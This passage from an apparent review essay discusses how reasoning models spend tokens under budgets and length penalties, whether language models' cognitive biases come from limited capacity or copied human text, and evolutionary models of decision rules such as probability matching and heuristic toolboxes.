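The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones. With 20 problems in random order, the correlation between a problem's position and the tokens used on it was −0.48. When the researchers assigned points at random, the correlation between points and tokens was only 0.11. The five models the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on just 40% of the problems in these longer exams. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it towards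 the problems worth more points.

This is better evidence of misallocation than long chains alone, because under a shared budget any token used on one problem could have been used on another. Appearing first on the page was no reason for a problem to get more of the budget.

### Paying for the same computation again

Thinking can improve a model's answers enough to justify the computation on every question and still use more computation than the answers require. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven models sequences of 20 to 60 letters, one letter per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The optimal rule weights every occurrence of a target letter equally.

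When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence, and the average log loss was close to that of a coin flip. When they could think first, the letters had nearly equal influence and the loss fell. In the reasoning chains the researchers inspected, the models usually went back through the letters and wrote down intermediate counts.

Thinking became much longer as the number of letters increased, but only slightly longer when the counts were closer. Exact counting requires roughly this pattern, so it isn't evidence of waste. Xue and colleagues are concerned that the model has to do the full computation in every trial. People and animals can learn to do frequent computations automatically, so most of the work happens during learning.

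Ten games with feedback in one conversation did not have this effect on the models. Their direct answers became more confident but gave less probability to the right letter. The games didn't change the models' weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether further training could produce a quick and accurate method. Without a penalty for using tokens, there is little pressure on a model that can already count in writing to learn such a method. The results may not apply to larger models, since those tested use at most 12 billion weights per token.

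### Asking for the wrong resource

A coding agent, a model that writes and revises programs, can respond to a failure by thinking more, looking for information or running tests. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, measured how much each option helps. They took failed programs and gave models every combination of three resources before a single revision: a planning step, a short specification of what the program must do, and the results of public tests. They scored the revised program by the share of hidden tests it passed.

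The table gives the gain in this score per thousand added tokens on 194 short programs, with each resource supplied alone.

| Model | Planning | Specification | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.13 | 1.18 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

(Specifications were only about 100 words long, so the actual gain from one was much smaller than its rate per thousand tokens.)

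If passing every hidden test earns 1 point and each thousand tokens used subtracts 0.05, getting the specification raises the net score for all four models, but planning raises it only for Qwen3-14B. Yet when the models could choose one resource, the three models other than GPT-5.6 chose test results in 95–100% of cases. On the short programs, these three achieved only 10–27% of the gain possible from choosing the best resource for each program, and did worse than if they had chosen at random. GPT-5.6 chose the specification about half the time and did no worse than random.

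The preference for tests may suit ordinary programming better than it suited this experiment. Another model wrote the specifications using the correct solutions, which a working agent would not have. On larger software projects, the passages of existing code that an agent could realistically retrieve gave almost no benefit. Lyu and colleagues also allowed only one revision, whereas an agent that revises repeatedly can use tests to decide when to stop. Requesting test results could therefore be a good heuristic in an agent's usual environment, although the three models kept using it here when a better option was available.

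### Putting the cost into the reward

Developers can penalize length by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with every token. In GRPO, this can have a much larger effect than intended. Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct, four with a reward of 0.99 and four slightly longer ones with 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, so training favors the shorter responses as strongly as it would favor the correct ones if four were right and four wrong.

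Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, avoided this by leaving out the division. They also objected that a uniform discount puts the same pressure on easy and hard questions. They therefore trained a small model (1.5 billion weights) to begin each response by choosing one of three modes. A correct answer in the long mode always earned 1 point. Correct answers in the two brief modes started with a higher reward, which fell with length. A correct answer therefore earned the most in the briefest mode if it took up to about 800 tokens, in the middle mode up to about 3,000, and in the long mode beyond that. During training, a brief response that exceeded its token limit counted as wrong, and a further adjustment kept the model from settling on a single mode.

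On 500 held-out MATH problems, the mean length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. Saving 1,985 tokens is worth losing 0.014 in accuracy if the penalty per thousand tokens is more than about 0.007. At the earlier penalty of 0.05, the saving is worth about seven times the loss.

The model used the briefest mode mostly on easy problems and the long mode mostly on hard ones. Without further training, it wrote 76% fewer tokens than the original model on grade-school word problems, but only 12% fewer on AIME. Part of the saving came from training in general, because a version restricted to the long mode also learned to write shorter responses without losing accuracy. But Kassenaar and colleagues estimate, from versions restricted to one mode, that a model without a choice of mode would need 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy on MATH.

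An earlier attempt on Countdown with two modes failed because the model soon used one mode for every problem. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and more thinking did not solve the remaining problems, so there was no advantage in using different lengths for different problems.

A strict token limit can teach a model to ration its tokens even if training doesn't explicitly penalise their use. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on sets of three problems that shared 1,024 tokens. With hard problems placed early, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised the average score from 0.49 to 1.15 out of 3. Some of this gain could come from better mathematics, but the model also lost a smaller share of its score because of the unfavourable order, 4% instead of 32%. Models can therefore learn some of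 the rationing that was missing in Fan and colleagues' exams.

This training carried over less well to a tighter limit of 512 tokens, where the score was 0.51. Zhao and colleagues' full method, which also taught the model to predict how much computation a problem would take and to skip problems it was likely to fail, scored 0.93.

### When a penalty removes needed steps

The effect of a length penalty depends on how much the extra tokens improve accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions whether it writes 500 tokens or 4,000. On hard questions, it is always wrong until it has written 8,000 tokens, when its accuracy rises to 60%. Any length penalty removes the 3,500 wasted tokens on easy questions. Thinking through hard questions is still worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.075 points per thousand tokens, because at that rate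 8,000 tokens lose 0.60 points, which is the model's expected gain. Above that rate, the model scores better by giving up at once.

A per-token penalty that suits a trained model may be too high earlier in training. If the model initially solves hard questions only 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.05 points per thousand tokens takes 0.40 points from an 8,000-token attempt whose expected reward is 0.10. The model would learn to give up before practice had improved its success rate. Applying the penalty as a multiplier on the reward for correct answers, as Kassenaar and colleagues did in the brief modes, avoids this problem if giving up earns nothing. A wrong answer then gets zero whatever its length, so even a small chance of success makes a long attempt worthwhile.

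Imposing a token limit on a model that wasn't trained with one is riskier. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models under progressively tighter limits and found that accuracy fell substantially, though it tended to fall less for models that normally wrote less. Redundant tokens at the end of a chain therefore don't mean that a developer can safely cut every chain to the same length.

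Even a separate budget for each question is imprecise. Guan and colleagues found that the redundant share differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two chains from the same model on the same question. A method that decides when to stop during the thinking could adjust to this variation, but the published one they tested fell short of the best possible stopping points.

The right amount of checking also depends on how much an error harms the user. With a penalty of 0.05 points per thousand tokens, a 500-token check that corrects 1% of answers loses 0.025 points and gains 0.01, so training would teach the model to skip it. For a user who is harmed ten times as much by a wrong answer, the same check gains 0.10 points and is well worth making. A model trained with a single token penalty would skip the check for both users unless it had also learned to adjust its effort to the stakes.

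## Are the biases of language models selected or copied from people?

Language models show some of the same cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgement, as people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question can pull an estimate towards it. A network with limited capacity might learn such a bias because the heuristic behind it saves storage or computation. But it might also learn the bias just because people show it in the training text, whether or not the heuristic saves anything.

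The two explanations often predict the same answer. In the cab problem, a network that can use only one number may answer 0.8, and so may a network that accurately predicts what people write. The two causes can also work together. If most writers follow a simple rule, a network that learns the rule gets a low loss with little computation, so training puts little pressure on it to learn anything better.

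### Early tests on GPT models

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 classic problems from psychology and found several human-like errors. The training text probably included such problems and their solutions, so Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 new puzzles of three familiar types for *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023). In one, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The intuitive answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59.

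| Respondent | Intuitive but wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Early models, up to GPT-3-babbage | below 5% |
| GPT-3-curie | 21% |
| GPT-3-davinci models | 70–90% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% |
| People | 55% |

If these errors came from too little capacity, larger models should have made fewer of them. Instead, the errors became far more common as the GPT-3 models grew, which fits copying better. The davinci models made them more often than people do, but copying could still explain this, because a model that always gives the most likely answer would always make an error that most people make. The evidence from the smallest models is weak, because they mostly gave evasive or unrelated answers and may not have understood the puzzles well enough to fall for them.

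Telling the best GPT-3 model to use algebra cut its intuitive errors from 80% to 29%, although only 28% of its answers were then correct. This could be because writing out steps gave the model computation it had lacked. But mentioning algebra also makes a prompt look like the start of a worked solution, which a model that imitates text well would continue in the usual way.

### Tracing biases to pretraining

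In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage of training the biases come from. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them with a benchmark from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks a manager what share of some resources to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the answer shifted in the direction expected of people.

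The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times, changing only the random seed, which affects such things as the order of the examples. If biases come from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar bias scores, but if biases come from pretraining, the similar scores should be among models that share a pretrained starting point.

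Bias scores varied considerably with the seed. The standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, was between 0.08 and 0.13 for the four combinations of model and dataset. The researchers treat any score within 0.088 of zero as no bias, so a typical difference between seeds could change whether a model counted as biased. In an extreme case, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with its three seeds for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Averages over the three seeds were steadier, but they correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

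To compare the two explanations, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and grouped the points in different ways. The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
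| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. When the researchers compared scores on individual scenarios, the models clustered more by pretraining (silhouette score 0.096) than by instruction data (0.014).

Pretraining therefore matters more than instruction data, but its score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the other models. The results support the paper's ranking of the two influences more strongly than its broader claim that pretraining primarily shapes the biases.

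They also don't show whether the biases pretraining produced came from the text or from the limits of the network. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training data, and any of these could explain the grouping. Training the same network on different text would isolate the effect of the text, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, avoided differences between architectures by following one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training. They studied repeated choices rather than errors of reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the model named the monarch every time they asked for a random popular butterfly, and 93% of the time when they put the question in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for an invitation. When they asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of its answers,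 but in only 13% when they used everyday settings.

Preferences that survived rewording rose from 9.8% of questions after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of RLVR, while those that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The stable preferences probably reflect the pretraining text, since naming a monarch butterfly doesn't obviously take less computation than naming another kind. But copying the text's frequencies would not by itself explain why later training made the answers so much more repetitive. The increase in repetition looks more like the amplification of existing habits seen in reinforcement learning.

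### Copying from descriptions of people

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested copying more directly by describing human behaviour in the prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. This choice is almost no evidence that people prefer Tenits, because 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen.

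Another experiment used abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. After reading an abstract, each model accepted or rejected a series of bets on a coin toss. The researchers used these choices to estimate how heavily the model weighed losses relative to gains, with 1 meaning equal weight.

| Estimate for people in the abstract | GPT-4o | Qwen |
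|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Without an abstract, GPT-4o's value was 1.09, so the abstract reporting strong loss aversion made it much more loss-averse, even though loss aversion is described in the research as a bias. However, the prompt instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, which strongly encourages them to follow the abstract. The experiment also didn't change the models' weights, so it is only indirect evidence about what models learn from similar reports in pretraining.

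The models copied people's preferences less often when doing so meant giving up money. In a version where people really did prefer one currency, the models could take a sure amount or a lottery that paid in either currency. When the sure amount was worth as much as the lottery, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only if it was in the preferred currency. When it was worth half as much, 17.0% did. A model that takes cost into account may therefore still be copying people.

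### Instrumental use and mimetic absorption

Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, proposed a similar distinction between the instrumental use of heuristics and their mimetic absorption. Instrumental use means the model has learned to switch to a heuristic when a full calculation is too demanding. Mimetic absorption means the model has picked up the heuristic from human text, and they expect such a heuristic to appear however demanding the task is.

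One study tested for absorption with variants of the Linda problem, a puzzle by Kahneman and Tversky. After reading a description that makes Linda sound like a feminist, people tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-4-Turbo never made the error in 100 trials that changed only Linda's name.

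In a new problem, the model read a paragraph about someone's hobby and judged whether the writer was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and like the hobby. It wrongly chose the combination 73% of the time. When asked instead whether the paragraph was written by someone with the job or by someone with the job who liked the hobby, it chose the second person 96% of the time.

The model probably got its perfect score by remembering a famous puzzle, because it didn't apply the same rule to unfamiliar problems. But its errors are not good evidence that it copied its biases from people. The researchers did not vary how much computation the problems required, so they could not tell whether the errors depended on it. Judging by how well a description fits also takes little computation, so a limited network might learn to do it without copying anyone.

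The researchers tested instrumental use with the beauty contest, a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is 0.9, the target cannot be above 90, so players can rule out higher numbers. If everyone does so, they can then rule out numbers above 81, and so on towards zero. The researchers told the models how many rounds of this reasoning to do. After 26 rounds, numbers up to about 6.5 are still possible, but GPT-4-Turbo picked 0.1 or less in more than 55% of trials.

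Mukherjee and Chang considered this jump to zero instrumental because it became more common with many rounds, and because GPT-4 did it more often than GPT-4-Turbo, which can take in far more text at once. But being able to take in more text does not give a model more computation per token, and both models had room to write out the whole calculation. Telling the models they had this room had no consistent effect. Mukherjee and Chang also accept that the models had memorised zero from explanations of the game.

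So the models seem to have copied the answer from text and used it mainly when the calculation was hard. The proposed distinction between selected and copied biases combines the question of where a heuristic came from with the separate question of when a model uses it.

### Which biases persist in newer models?

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models do not make the errors that earlier models made on classic cognitive tests. They may succeed because they are familiar with the tests, as with the Linda problem.

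In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on less familiar questions from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.

| Bias | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 |
| Availability (judging by what comes to mind easily) | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of past investment) | −0.07 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 |
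| Framing (responding to whether an option sounds like a gain or a loss) | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 |

Each bias had just five questions, so only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. Every model showed anchoring in the human direction and framing in the opposite direction. Neither copying people's choices nor saving computation explains a reversed bias. Kraishan suggests that training models to give "rational" answers may have overcorrected them, but did not test this. Some negative scores may not be errors, since a decision-maker who cared only about expected value would also score negatively on the loss-aversion questions.

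Models that reason before answering were no less biased than similar models that don't. Claude's biases did not shrink as its average thinking increased from zero to about 600 tokens. This is some evidence that a shortage of computation isn't the cause of the biases, though 600 tokens is not much thinking by current standards.

Anchoring may have another explanation. In ordinary writing, a number that comes just before an estimate is often relevant to it. Someone who asks whether to allocate more than 74% probably has a reason for mentioning 74%. A Bayes-optimal predictor of text would therefore move its estimate towards the number, even if its training data contained no examples of people making anchoring errors.

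### What would distinguish selection from copying?

Biases that people don't share are the easiest to distinguish from copied ones. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied models' answers to moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' answers depended on whether the question was framed as "yes" or "no", but people's answers did not. The models are therefore unlikely to have copied this bias from human judgements. The bias may save computation, but it could also be a side effect of fine-tuning.

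A bias that grows as capacity shrinks would be better evidence of selection. The models compared should differ only in size and share the same training data, unlike the GPT models that Hagendorff and colleagues compared. They should all understand the questions, which researchers could check with versions that have no tempting wrong answer. If smaller models still made the human error more often, limited capacity would be a likely cause, whereas copying would be more likely if larger models did.

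Networks trained without human data provide the clearest evidence that biases can arise without copying. The small networks described earlier neglected base rates even though they had never seen people do so, which shows that limited capacity can produce the error. A language model has both limited capacity and millions of human examples, so the same error in a language model could come from either or both.

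An experiment with artificial text could distinguish selected biases from copied ones. Researchers could write thousands of problems like the cab problem, give each one the correct Bayesian answer, and train language models of several sizes on them. Any base-rate neglect in the smaller models could not have come from the text. In a second set, the answers could leave out the base rate only when the witness's name begins with a vowel. This rule saves no computation, because a model has to learn the correct calculation as well as the exception. A model that followed the rule on new problems would be copying a bias whose only benefit is more accurate prediction of the text.

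## What do models of natural selection show about which decision rules survive?

Language models may have copied some of their biases from people, who may have acquired them through natural selection. An inherited way of making decisions spreads if the individuals who use it leave more descendants, and biologists and economists have built mathematical models of which decision rules spread in which environments. Some of these models produce behaviour that looks Bayesian, while others produce short memories or choices that break basic rules of consistency.

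### Choosers that cannot reason

*The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory* (Lo and Zhang, 2021) derives Bayesian behaviour in a population of individuals that cannot reason. Each individual lives for one period, chooses once between two actions and leaves some number of offspring. It follows a rule that gives the probability of choosing the first action for any record of past conditions, and its offspring inherit that rule unchanged.

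In the running example, individuals choose whether to build a shelter by the river or on the plateau. Only those by the river have offspring if it is sunny, and only those on the plateau do if it rains.

The main result depends on three assumptions about the environment. First, everyone in a generation faces the same conditions, so all those who make the same choice have the same number of offspring. Second, conditions may depend on the past, but the probabilities that govern them do not drift. Third, the influence of past conditions eventually fades. The model has no mutation, so a rule can win only if some individuals have it at the start.

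### Why a population should match probabilities

Suppose condition A occurs in 75% of generations and condition B in the rest, at random. Individuals who choose correctly have two offspring, and the others have none. If a share f of the individuals with some rule choose A, their numbers are multiplied by 2f when A occurs and by 2(1 − f) when B occurs. Over many generations, the average growth in the logarithm of their numbers is

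ln 2 + 0.75 ln f + 0.25 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is 0.75/f − 0.25/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.75. The fastest-growing rule therefore chooses A 75% of the time, a strategy biologists call probability matching or bet hedging.

| Probability of choosing A | Expected offspring per individual | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
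| 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 |

Each individual does best by always choosing A. But if all the individuals with the same rule do that, they leave no descendants the first time B occurs.

Apart from the constant, the growth formula is the expected log loss from the coin example with its sign reversed. The best share therefore equals the best forecast, and when individuals have evidence about the conditions, it equals the Bayesian forecast given that evidence. In one of Lo and Zhang's examples, the chance of sun in each period is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and individuals receive a signal about which it is. If the signal is right 80% of the time and indicates the sunnier state, the best share by the river is 0.68, the same as the forecast after one head in the coin example. Individuals don't calculate this share, but those whose inherited rule produces it after such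 a signal leave more descendants in the long run.

The population as a whole also changes in a Bayesian way. Suppose half of it chooses A with probability 0.75 and the other half with probability 0.5. After one generation in which A occurs, the first group makes up 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6 of the population. Someone who initially thought A was equally likely to have a 75% or a 50% chance of occurring would, by Bayes' rule, assign the same probability of 0.6 to the 75% chance after seeing A occur. Lo and Zhang point out that the general formula for such population changes has the same form as Bayes' rule, with reproductive success in place of the probability of the evidence. The match is exact here because only individuals that choose correctly reproduce. In other environments, reproductive success need not correspond to a probability.

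The probability-matching part of the result holds under fewer conditions than the rest. If individuals faced independent weather instead of sharing it, a large population that always chose A would grow by a factor of 1.5 per generation, compared with 1.25 for matching. Lo and Zhang prove that independent risks always favour the action with the higher expected number of offspring given the evidence. Matching can also do worse when everyone shares the risk. If a wrong choice still produced one offspring instead of none, always choosing A would give a long-run growth factor of 1.68, compared with 1.61 for matching.

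All these rules use the evidence in a Bayesian way, but they pursue different goals. To predict which one would evolve in a real species, a biologist would need to know how widely its members shared their risks and how harmful their mistakes were. Lo and Zhang say the behaviour only resembles Bayesian inference, because the individuals do not represent probabilities and selection acts on reproduction rather than the accuracy of beliefs.

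### When a short memory grows faster

Lo and Zhang also asked how much of the past an individual should use. If the next state depends only on the last few periods, even a perfect Bayesian would ignore older records. The question is harder when the environment drifts. They simulated environments that combined a process with fixed-length memory and a random walk, which wanders without settling around any particular level. Individuals estimated the next state by averaging the last m states and acted on the estimate.

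Over 30,000 generations, the best value of m was one or two in most of the environments. A long memory helped only if the environment also had a long memory and drifted little. Lo and Zhang offer this as an explanation of the recency effect, which is people's tendency to give recent events extra weight. Their explanation does not assume any penalty for storing or processing information.

The averaging rule imposed in the simulation may explain part of this result. A plain average weights every remembered state equally, so an individual can discount old information only by forgetting it completely. A Bayesian predictor that knew how the environment changed could use a longer record and give older states gradually less weight. The simulation is good evidence that recent events should get more weight in a drifting environment, but weaker evidence that a short memory is itself an advantage.

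Another reason to use little evidence is that collecting it can reduce the number of offspring. In Lo and Zhang's model, individuals can collect several signals about the chance of sun and follow the majority, but each signal leaves them with fewer offspring. In the table, each signal is right 80% of the time, and m signals divide the number of offspring by 1 + 0.02m. The table shows growth as a multiple of the number of offspring that a correct choice produces.

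| Signals | Chance that the majority is right | Growth before the cost | Growth after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.562 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.580 | 0.527 |

The best number of signals to collect is three. If each signal were right only 55% of the time, collecting none would be best, and if it were right 99% of the time, one would be enough. This is the same resource-rational trade-off, measured in offspring instead of points. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, argue more generally that if attention, memory and planning use biological resources, this limits how much intelligence selection produces.

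### When one error costs more than another

In the shelter example, both kinds of mistake were equally bad. But when an animal hears a rustle in the grass, running from nothing wastes a little energy, while ignoring a predator may be fatal. Error management theory, developed by the psychologist Martie Haselton and colleagues, predicts that selection will then favour a bias towards the less harmful mistake.

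Suppose an animal loses 20 units if it stays put when a predator is present and 1 unit if it runs when there is none. If the probability of a predator is p, the animal loses 20p on average by staying and 1 − p by running. Running is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. At a probability of 10%, an animal that always runs is wrong nine times out of ten, but it loses 0.9 units on average, compared with 2 for an animal that always stays.

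Haselton and colleagues have applied this reasoning to human beliefs. Superstition, for example, could come from a tendency to see causes where there are none, if missing a real cause did more harm in the past than believing in a false one. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, report an objection that McKay and Charles Efferson made in 2010, that the calculation requires a bias in what the animal does but not in what it believes. People who accurately believe that a crash is unlikely can still fasten their seat belts, because doing so takes so little effort.

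Defenders of biased belief can reply that selection acts on behaviour, so a distorted belief can spread as easily as an accurate one if it leads to the same actions. Boudry and colleagues list several ways an organism can achieve the same result, including a fixed sequence of actions, a learned reflex, a built-in bias in its beliefs, and reasoning about probabilities and potential losses. An animal incapable of such reasoning would have to rely on one of the others. Selection could therefore produce biased belief, but this doesn't show that it did so in people, who can reason this way.

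Changing how much harm each error does would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose an animal runs only when it believes a predator is more likely than not. To run at a true probability of 1/21, it must overestimate the odds by a factor of 20. If a miss now did 2 units of harm instead of 20, the right threshold would rise to 1/3. An animal with accurate beliefs could adjust its behaviour, but one with a fixed bias in its beliefs would still run at 1/21. A biased belief should also affect other decisions. For example, someone who overestimated the danger would accept bad odds in a bet that a predator was there.

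### Consistent goals and inconsistent choices

Economists usually require rational choices to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also require independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a third option should not change the preference between the first two. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can break both rules, because an option available now may soon disappear or a better one may reappear.

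For example, suppose an animal has three minutes to feed. Food A provides 6 units and takes one minute to eat, while food B provides 10 units and takes three minutes. Each disappears unless the animal takes it immediately. Food C provides 4 units, takes one minute and is always replaced.

| Foods on offer | Best plan | Total food | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | 10 | B |
| B and C | C three times | 12 | C |
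| A and C | A, then C twice | 14 | A |
| A, B and C | A, then C twice | 14 | A |

The animal chooses B over A, A over C, and C over B, so its choices are circular. Adding C also changes its choice between A and B. Yet it always gets as much food as possible, and its preferences between whole plans are perfectly consistent. Its choices violate the axioms only because an observer applies them to the first item chosen and ignores what the animal can eat next. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a small developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different amounts of time to renovate, so whether a third house is available can change which of two others is the better purchase.

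This model shows that violations can be adaptive, but each observed violation still needs its own explanation. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred one odour to another by about two to one. Adding a third odour, which attracted only about 10% of the worms, reversed the preference, again by about two to one. The study traces such reversals to interactions between odours within single sensory neurons, which explains how they arise but not whether they help a worm find food.

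Hunger and other changes in an animal's condition could also make its choices look inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* stresses that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option itself. An animal can therefore prefer a large meal when starving and a safer, smaller one when full without being inconsistent.

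Selection can also produce choices that satisfy the axioms. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male fruit flies ranked several genetic lines of females in a consistent order, and that their preferences increased the number of offspring they had. Such direct evidence is harder to find for violations of the axioms. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* leaves open for future studies whether decision biases occur in wild populations and how much they affect fitness.

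Some mistakes may have no benefit, even in the animal's natural environment. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may all perform well where they evolved but perform very differently from one another in a new setting, such as a laboratory. Selection then does little to favour the rule that would also do well in the new setting.

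### The adaptive toolbox

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose that evolution has equipped people with an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of simple heuristics that each suit a particular kind of environment. Take-the-best is one of these heuristics.

The gaze heuristic is another example. To catch a high ball, people and dogs fix their eyes on it and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant, which brings them to the right place. Boudry and colleagues report that baseball players predict the landing point very badly when they are not allowed to run, so their skill doesn't seem to depend on calculating where the ball will land. Most fielders do not know that they use this rule.

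A person using the recognition heuristic who recognises only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger one. In a test on German cities, Americans did better than Germans, who recognised too many of the names to use the rule. In a research report, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development contrasts research on such heuristics with the study of how a nearly omniscient being would behave. It argues that a heuristic that matches its environment can be fast without being less accurate, which fits the less-is-more effects described earlier.

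The toolbox theory includes two claims: that people's heuristics suit their environments, and that evolution made them do so. Evidence that the gaze heuristic helps people catch balls supports only the first claim, because people could have learned the heuristic instead.

### Can selection find a good toolbox?

Lo and Zhang's model assumes that the best rule is already present in the population, so it cannot settle this question. In *How did Homo Heuristicus Become Ecologically Rational?*, Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues (2015) asked whether evolution alone could find a good toolbox of heuristics.

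Otworowska and colleagues represented each heuristic as a chain of yes/no questions, each with an action attached. The individual goes through the questions in order and takes the action attached to the first "yes". Another chain of questions, the selector, determines which heuristic in the toolbox to use. A toolbox's fitness is the proportion of situations in which it gives the right action, and they call it ecologically rational if it is right in at least half of them.

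Otworowska and colleagues begin their argument by counting the possible toolboxes. A small environment with ten yes/no features has 1,024 situations, each with one right action out of 50. Even a toolbox with three selector questions and three heuristics of three questions each can take about 2 × 10^27 forms. They estimate that about two in a billion random toolboxes are ecologically rational. At that rate, a population of 500 producing new toolboxes at random would need about a million generations to find one, or about 16 million years at 15 years per generation.

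The estimate is much too pessimistic about evolution because it leaves out selection, which can preserve partial improvements. By the researchers' own figures, a toolbox needs eight correct parts to be right half the time, and those parts have about 10^10 possible combinations. But three of the parts are enough to make the toolbox right in 25% of situations, and those three have only 5,000 combinations. The next two parts have 500 combinations and add 12.5 percentage points, and the last three have 5,000 and add another 12.5. If selection preserved each gain, about 10,500 random trials would be enough on average to find all eight parts, and a population of 500 could make that many in 21 generations.

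Their simulations are a better test because they include selection. The researchers generated each environment from a toolbox with 30 elements, so a perfect solution always existed. Each population started with 500 simple random toolboxes, which then changed through mutation and crossover (combining parts from two parents). In the first condition, an individual that was never right had a 65% chance of surviving to reproduce, compared with 81% for one that was right half the time. The other conditions raised either the death rate or the number of offspring. The researchers ran each condition 20 times.

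| Condition | Populations that survived | Average fitness, all populations | Average fitness, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal death rate | 0% | 0.028 | none |
| Higher death rate | 20% | 0.041 | 0.071 |
| More offspring | 80% | 0.041 | 0.044 |

Even in surviving populations, the average toolbox was right in no more than about 7% of situations. The best individual in a generation did better, with a fitness between 0.1 and 0.4 in the first condition, but none came close to being reliably right. Having more offspring helped populations survive without making their decisions much better.

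These results show that selection can fail to find good heuristics, but not that it generally does. The populations in the first condition had little time to improve, since many died out within 100 generations. At the given survival chances and an average of 1.33 offspring per survivor, even a population that was right in 20% of situations would shrink by about 3% per generation. The researchers also kept the mutation rate the same in every condition, and they point out that the offspring of an unusually good toolbox are likely to be worse than their parent. With less mutation, more offspring would inherit a good toolbox intact, and improvements might accumulate.

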